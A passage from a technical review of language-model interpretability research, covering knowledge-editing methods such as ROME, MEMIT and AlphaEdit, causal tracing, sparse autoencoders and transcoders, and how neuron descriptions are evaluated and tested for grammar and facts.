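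*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) is the most useful independent test of AlphaEdit. It confirmed the main CounterFact scores at 2,000 edits and then tested larger numbers of edits. The table shows how often the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one.

| | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
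| Llama 3 8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

Guessing between the two answers would give a score near 50 percent. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the unused directions may have filled up, but GPT-J's recovery is hard to reconcile with that, and they don't rule out an error in the evaluation. The separate ability tests are more convincing. By 10,000 edits, Llama 3 8B's score had fallen from about 0.6 to 0.1 on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and from over 0.8 to under 0.1 on yes-or-no questions about a text. Its CoLA score declined too, mostly after 5,000 to 7,000 edits, and so did its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

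How well the method works also depends on the model's design. It scored 99.8 percent on Qwen2.5-3B but only 45.3 percent on Gemma-2-2B. Gemma rescales the feedforward output before adding it to the residual stream, so a calculated change may end up larger or smaller than intended. Phi-3 scored 46.4 percent before editing and 48.9 percent after. The unedited model gave "Paris" and "Berlin" nearly equal probability, which points to a problem with the test setup.

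The most worrying result for grammar is that Suresh and Hariharan's edited models generated incoherent text, even though the probability scores matched those in the original paper. A flaw in the text-generation program caused part of the problem. Replacing the program brought the unedited models closer to their published consistency scores, but the edited models' text remained incoherent. Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether this was due to the editing or another fault in the code.

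Probability scores can overstate the success of even a single edit. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared the usual tests with an evaluation designed to resemble real use, applying each edit to a fresh copy of the model. These are results for a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters:

| | ROME, usual test | ROME, realistic test | MEMIT, usual test | MEMIT, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
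| ZsRE (questions and answers) | 96.4% | 74.1% | 95.0% | 68.5% |
| CounterFact | 99.6% | 83.6% | 99.7% | 79.7% |
| QAEdit | 95.5% | 58.5% | 92.9% | 55.2% |

Since each model had received only one edit, accumulated damage can't explain the gap.

### Editing a layer that does not hold the fact

Editing methods such as ROME choose a layer using causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject and then restores internal states. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether an edit works best in the layers where tracing locates that particular fact. They made edits at several depths for each of 652 facts that GPT-J predicted correctly.

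In layer 6, which ROME edits by default in GPT-J, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Across the tested layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent.

ROME succeeds in almost every layer, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. It reached 99 percent of the maximum possible improvement in layer 6 and over 96 percent in every tested layer except the last. Hase and colleagues therefore also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average, which left room for another factor, but tracing explained at most 3.2 percentage points more. The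 relationship was clearest when they trained the model to give the true answer despite noise in the subject, a task that closely copies the conditions of tracing.

ROME's formula makes the result easier to understand. ROME searches for any output $v_*$ that produces "Rome", then updates *W* to return it, whatever *W* returned before. In the toy layer, the edit would have worked just as well if *W* had originally returned (0, 0) for Canada. Hase and colleagues suggest that information builds up over many layers, so a strong enough change in one layer can override what the others contribute.

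A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited weights held the old fact. Meng and colleagues supported their account partly by showing that edits generalise best in the middle layers and at the subject's last token, as tracing would predict. The editing and tracing results match when averaged over many facts, but not when compared layer by layer for individual facts. Likewise, even if researchers could edit grammatical agreement and capital cities equally well in one layer, the model might store them in different places.

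This criticism applies less to tracing itself, which measures where information about the subject affects the answer. Hase and colleagues accept its evidence that early and middle feedforward layers play a role at the subject's last token. They dispute only the inference that tracing shows the best place to edit.

*Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing* (2024) restricted factual edits either to a circuit identified with BLiMP's determiner-noun agreement sentences or to the rest of the network. New facts were easier to write into the rest of the network than into the circuit, and easiest when the edit could use the whole model. The study takes the agreement circuit's resistance to editing as a sign that such circuits are rich in knowledge, but Hase and colleagues' results make that inference doubtful. Testing agreement after each edit would be a more direct use of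 the same setup.

### Removing memorised text

Researchers can also try to delete what a model has memorised and see which skills remain. Rank reduction sorts the parts of a matrix by strength. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) sorts them by curvature, which is how sharply the model's error rises when its weights move in a given direction.

Suppose 1,000 texts all rely on one direction, with a curvature of 1 for each text. One of them is memorised and also relies on a second direction, with a curvature of 100 for that text. Averaged over all the texts, the curvature is 1 for the shared direction and 0.1 for the second. Deleting directions with low average curvature should then remove the memorised text and keep what many texts share.

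The study estimates curvature with a method called K-FAC, which needs two averages for each weight matrix:

$$A = \text{average of } k k^{\top}, \qquad G = \text{average of } g g^{\top}$$

Here *g* is the gradient of the error with respect to the layer's output. A weight direction that combines an eigenvector of *A* (eigenvalue α) with one of *G* (eigenvalue γ) has an estimated curvature of αγ. *A* is the same as ROME's matrix *C*, up to a constant. AlphaEdit writes new facts where α is small. Curvature also tends to be low there, so pruning a model by removing low-curvature directions could delete facts that AlphaEdit had added. There seem to be no experiments on pruning models edited with AlphaEdit in this way.

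Deleting low-curvature weights suppressed memorised text better than a strong competing method trained directly for that purpose. It also affected logical reasoning, fact recall and arithmetic to different degrees. This is good evidence that some parts of a weight matrix matter more for some abilities than for others. It is weaker evidence for a clean division between memory and skill because, as the study acknowledges, directions with low average curvature might hold precise and sophisticated structure that is rarely used, instead of memorised text.

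It would be useful to add grammar to these tests. Regular plurals and common agreement patterns occur in almost every text, so they should depend on high-curvature directions and survive. Rare irregular forms might disappear along with rare facts. If they did, the division would depend more on how many texts use a piece of information than on whether it is grammatical or factual.

### Edits to word forms

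Few studies have tried to edit grammar itself. Niu and colleagues set out to test editing methods on agreement, using BLiMP's minimal pairs. The MEMIT study explicitly excludes linguistic knowledge from its scope. I found no published attempt to edit a past tense or a derivational suffix with these methods, and no study that tests a model on BLiMP's minimal pairs before and after thousands of factual edits.

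Such a check would take little work, because BLiMP already supplies the sentences and the test requires only the probabilities of two forms. It would also detect damage that the fluency score misses. It should include rare and irregular words, because *C* protects them least.

Editing the past tense of "walk" through the key for that verb would probably affect little else. Changing the past tense of many verbs at once would more likely require altering what late feedforward layers add at the last position, where GPT-2 Medium's transferable past-tense vector was found.

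## Explaining neurons when grammar and facts share them

The same feedforward layer can help choose "are", supply "Warsaw" and promote "the", so describing what it does requires deciding how to divide it up. Single neurons are an obvious choice, but later layers receive only the sum of their outputs, which Geva and colleagues found about as hard to interpret as a random vector.

Many researchers therefore train a second network to find more readable units. A sparse autoencoder takes the layer's output *y* and tries to rebuild it from a few active parts:

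$$z = \text{ReLU}(yE + b), \qquad \hat y = zD + c$$

Each entry of *z* is the activation of one feature, and the corresponding row of *D* is the direction the feature adds. Training rewards a close match between $\hat y$ and *y* but penalises active features, so only a few are active at a time. Some versions instead keep only the *k* largest entries of *z*. A transcoder has the same form, but it takes the layer's input and predicts the layer's output. It is a feedforward layer with sparser activations, so its features are the closest counterpart to the original neurons.

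### Scores for neurons and features

Ye and colleagues compared all these units on SAEBench, a set of tests designed for sparse autoencoders. The table shows results for the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

| | All neurons | Ten strongest neurons | Autoencoder | Transcoder | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of output reproduced | 100% | 16% | 70% | 64% | 100% |
| Description score | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
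| Detecting a property from a few units | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Splitting one concept over several units (lower is better) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.007 |
| Separating correlated properties | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

For the description score, a language model describes the texts that activate a unit and then uses the description to predict which new texts will activate it. Ye and colleagues conclude that features offer only a limited advantage over neurons. In a causal test, changing the selected units was supposed to change one attribute of an entity, such as Japan's capital. All the methods succeeded in about 1 percent of cases or fewer.

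In the last column, descriptions of neurons in an untrained model scored 0.68, only 0.03 below those of the trained neurons, although an untrained model has learned neither grammar nor facts. The gap was larger in Llama-3.1-8B, at about 0.10. The differences between methods are also small relative to the reported uncertainty, so the similar scores may partly mean that the benchmark can't distinguish the methods well. Keeping only the ten strongest neurons makes them easier to describe, but these neurons reproduce just 16 percent of the variation in the layer's output.

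One of the researchers also sorted 50 units of each kind by hand, without knowing where they came from. Clear patterns appeared in 14 neurons, 15 autoencoder features and 27 transcoder features. Sixteen of those transcoder features concerned surface details such as a particular word or punctuation mark. Geva and colleagues had found a pattern in every neuron they examined, but they required only three matching fragments out of 25.

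Transcoder features and neurons also differ in content. For 66 percent of transcoder features, no neuron's output vector pointed in even a roughly similar direction (a cosine similarity of 0.3 or more). Only 527 feature-neuron pairs matched closely, in a layer with 9,216 neurons. Ye and colleagues could not tell whether the transcoder had separated concepts that the neurons combine or had produced features that the model doesn't use.

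### Descriptions that fit only the strongest activations

Suppose a neuron activates most strongly on "Poland", "Finland" and "Ireland". It could equally be responding to European countries, the ending *-land* or proper nouns in general. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to test the neuron on "Portugal", "farmland" and "Margaret".

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL in this way. They sampled 300 descriptions from the best-scoring 0.6 percent. The neurons fired on 64 percent of the test phrases that fitted their descriptions, and only 50 percent of the phrases they fired on fitted the descriptions. For example, a neuron for "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and one for "reflexive pronouns" fired on "themselves" but not "herself".

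The original scores missed such errors because they used only ten excerpts per neuron, five with strong activations and five chosen at random. Suppose the description is "the years 2000 and 2001", but the neuron fires only on "2000". The score can reveal the error only if a random excerpt contains "2001". If a share *p* of all excerpts does, the probability is

$$1 - (1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

With *p* = 0.1 percent, the error has about a 0.5 percent chance of showing up. A similar error could go unnoticed for a neuron that fires only on "children" but is described as "irregular plurals", because most other irregular plurals are rare.

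Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect the model's answers. They used prompts about grammar and facts, including "They play piano every day, so I believe yesterday they also" and "The capital of Canada is". They replaced the activations of selected neurons with those from a run with a different word in the prompt. Neurons selected by their descriptions changed the answer about as often as random neurons, except those with descriptions about numbers, which changed it more often. Neurons whose activations closely tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect, but it took hundreds of them. The team found no task in which a single neuron changed the answer.

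A correct description can fail this test, because patching can't detect what two prompts share, such as a neuron's equal response to any country. But anyone using the descriptions to choose which neurons to edit would have done about as well choosing at random.

More recent checks separate the ways in which a description can be wrong. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, use four measures:

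| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Clarity | Whether new texts written from the description activate the unit |
| Responsiveness | Whether natural texts that fit the description activate it more than others |
| Purity | Whether its strong activations are limited to such texts |
| Faithfulness | Whether changing the unit makes the model write more about the concept |

Clarity compares the activation $a_c$ on a text written from the description with the activation $a_n$ on a random natural text:

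$$\text{clarity} = \lvert 2\,P(a_c > a_n) - 1 \rvert$$

This score is 0 if the description is useless and 1 if it separates the two groups perfectly. Because of the absolute value, a neuron can also score well if the concept makes its activation strongly negative, which can happen in gated layers.

One feature responded to the fixed phrase "under someone's belt", but its description named only the topic "belt". The description scored well on responsiveness and purity because the natural texts that activated the feature contained the word. It scored badly on clarity because new sentences about belts did not activate the feature.

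Puri and colleagues also examined published descriptions of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Many scored high on the older measure but had low purity. Selecting the top 10 percent by the older score barely improved clarity and responsiveness, and it made purity worse. Puri and colleagues found autoencoder features harder to describe than neurons, whereas the description scores of Ye and colleagues slightly favoured the features, so the ranking evidently depends on the test.

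The choice of negative examples matters too. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) has a language model write 40 sentences that should activate a neuron and 40 unrelated to its description. If a neuron responds to *-land*, the description "European countries" could pass this test, because the unrelated sentences are unlikely to contain "farmland". The test would be harder to pass if some negative examples shared a spelling, phrase or part of speech with the positive ones.

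*ADAG* (2026) describes what triggers a neuron separately from the continuations it promotes or suppresses. This separation suits neurons such as the one in OPT that fires on "weather" and promotes "patterns". However, *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out that many neurons may have no single correct description because they respond to several unrelated things.

### Features for Russian word endings

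Russian marks much of its grammar with word endings. For example, *kniga* ("book") becomes *knigu* as a direct object. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, found features for such endings in the feedforward outputs of Llama 3.2 1B.

They used existing autoencoders with 131,072 features for each of the model's 16 layers, and looked for features specific to one of 15 languages. A feature had to be active on more than 10 percent of the tokens and in at least 98 percent of the texts in that language, and less than half as often in any other language. Of about two million features, 540 met these criteria, including 26 for Russian. GPT-4.1 described each feature from its 40 strongest examples. According to these descriptions, Russian features in layers 4 and 6 respond to prefixes and other word parts,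 and those in layers 7 to 12 to stems, suffixes, case, tense and aspect (roughly, whether an action is complete). The selection would miss a feature for a rare suffix, since it would not be active often enough.

These features are good evidence that information about word forms appears in feedforward outputs, but their individual descriptions are less certain. Across all the languages, the descriptions predicted whether a feature was active on new text with about 75 percent accuracy, against 50 percent for guessing. The tokeniser also splits many Russian words into short pieces, so a feature that detects a frequent final piece could look like a suffix feature. An English feature for the piece "er" might respond to "corner", where "er" is not a suffix, as well as to "teacher".

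Feature 56594 in layer 10 is counted as a Russian feature but responds to names. It helped cause an error when Andrylie and colleagues used the features to identify languages. A German sentence about the chess player Olga Girja gave her name in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. The feature was active on both versions, and the classifier chose Russian. The classifier also used 26 Russian features and only 13 German ones, which may have contributed to the error.

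Suppressing all the features for one language mainly raised perplexity in that language, which suggests that the features matter to the model. But in a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, suppressing the Russian features in every layer lowered accuracy in English from 81 to 58 percent, close to guessing. When Andrylie and colleagues suppressed them only in layers 3 to 13, which include the layers with suffix features, Russian accuracy stayed at 60 percent. Neither experiment measured whether the model still chose the right endings. A more direct test would be to suppress one supposed case feature and compare the probabilities of *kniga* and *knigu*.

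### When GPT-2's last layer helps

Seven neurons in the last feedforward layer of GPT-2 small fire on most tokens. Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, named some of them after inspecting the tokens that activated them most, and warned that he had not validated the names independently. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh gave the same neurons different names:

| Neuron | Earlier name | Later name | Examples in the later study |
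|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | General punctuation | Clausal continuation | "and", "but", "also" |
| 2361 | Subordinate clauses | Syntactic elaboration | "that", "while", "neither" |
| 2460 | Content words | Relational embedding | "an", "into", "per" |

The names for neuron 2361 are compatible, but those for neuron 2460 are nearly opposites, since "an", "into" and "per" are function words. All seven plausibly track some aspect of sentence structure or word class, but their exact roles remain unclear.

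Balogh then grouped 204,800 tokens by how many of the seven neurons were active, and measured how the layer changed the probability of the correct next token:

| Active neurons | Number of tokens | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 206 | +18.7 |
| 1 | 913 | +9.4 |
| 2 | 3,051 | +4.5 |
| 3 | 6,283 | +3.0 |
| 4 | 12,617 | +1.4 |
| 5 | 34,155 | −0.4 |
| 6 | 69,625 | −1.4 |
| 7 | 77,950 | −2.0 |

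When five or more neurons are active, as they are for 89 percent of the tokens, the layer lowers the average probability of the correct token. Balogh calls the layer counterproductive in these cases and suggests skipping it when all seven are active. But with all seven active, the layer moved the correct token into first place 7,674 times and out of it 3,530 times. The earlier study also found that removing the layer raises perplexity by 10.1 percent when all seven neurons agree, compared with 43.3 percent when agreement breaks down.

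These results can all be true, because the measures weight errors differently. Suppose the layer changes the probability of the correct token from 90 to 80 percent in one text and from 1 to 5 percent in another. The average probability falls from 45.5 to 42.5 percent. Perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the two probabilities, improves from 10.5 to 5. So whether the layer hurts the model depends on the measure, and skipping it could make the model worse.

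Another neuron, number 2123, shows that a reliable signal need not be an important cause. It fires on 94.7 percent of tokens when none of the seven neurons is active and on 0.5 percent when all are. None of 1,000 comparison groups of neurons with similar firing rates showed such a strong relationship, and neither did an untrained GPT-2. Yet setting neuron 2123 to zero changes perplexity by less than 0.1 percent. (The two studies disagree about how often it fires. At a threshold of 0.1, one gives 11.3 percent of tokens and the other 70.9 percent, although the later one also counts negative activations.)

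The same layer also shifts the model's prediction between facts and function words. For "In 1969, astronauts landed on the", the model already favours "moon" before the layer. Five neurons, including neuron 2123, push the prediction towards "the", and the remaining neurons bring it back to "moon". Balogh saw this pattern in 10 of 12 prompts.

For 160 factual prompts, Balogh also read the neurons' combined contributions as tokens. The correct answer was among the top ten tokens for only 18 prompts, and for none of the 15 about capitals. He concludes that the layer adjusts predictions and doesn't retrieve facts. The result for capitals is reasonable evidence against a list of capitals in that layer, but not against a general shift from countries to capitals, like the one Lv and colleagues described in the layer before it. Balogh studied only one small model and encyclopedic text. He expects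 a similar arrangement in the last layer of larger models, but hasn't tested this.

### Testing a claim about one neuron

Suppose a neuron fires on "The capital of Poland is", and ablating it makes "Warsaw" less likely. It might store the link between Poland and Warsaw, but a few more prompts could rule that out:

| Prompt | Result that counts against a stored link |
|---|---|
| "The capital of Kenya is" | The neuron fires, so it may serve all capitals or the phrase "capital of" |
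| "The colour of the door is" | It fires, so it may respond to the sentence pattern |
| "Poland is governed from" | It stays inactive, so it may depend on the wording |
| "The capital of Wugland is" | It fires, although the model can't have stored a capital for an invented country |

New words are also useful for studying grammar, but the expected result is the opposite. A neuron that implements a general plural rule should also work for "wugs". Since the tokeniser will probably split "wugs", the comparison should include familiar words split into the same number of pieces.

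Experiments need a separate control for word frequency. A neuron that promotes the city most often mentioned with a country would promote "Warsaw" for Poland, just as a neuron for capitals would, but for Australia it would probably promote "Sydney" rather than "Canberra". For grammar, the test should include rare plurals. It should also include words that usually, but not necessarily, occur with plurals, such as "scattered", which BERT's plural neuron also promoted.

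The ablation also needs a grammatical control. If removing the neuron weakens the model's preference for *are* after "The keys to the cabinet" as much as it weakens the prediction of "Warsaw", the neuron isn't specific to the fact. An unchanged preference is only weak evidence that the neuron is specific, because agreement can depend on many neurons and attention heads.

Finally, the result should include the final choice, the probabilities and a comparison with a close alternative. In the following invented example, ablation raises the score of "the" by about 1.4 and changes no other score:

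| | Warsaw | Kraków | the | All other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ablation | 40% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| After ablation | 25% | 6.25% | 50% | 18.75% |

"Warsaw" loses 15 points and is no longer the top answer because the neuron was suppressing "the". "Warsaw" is still four times as likely as "Kraków", exactly as before, even though the drop looks like damage to a stored fact.
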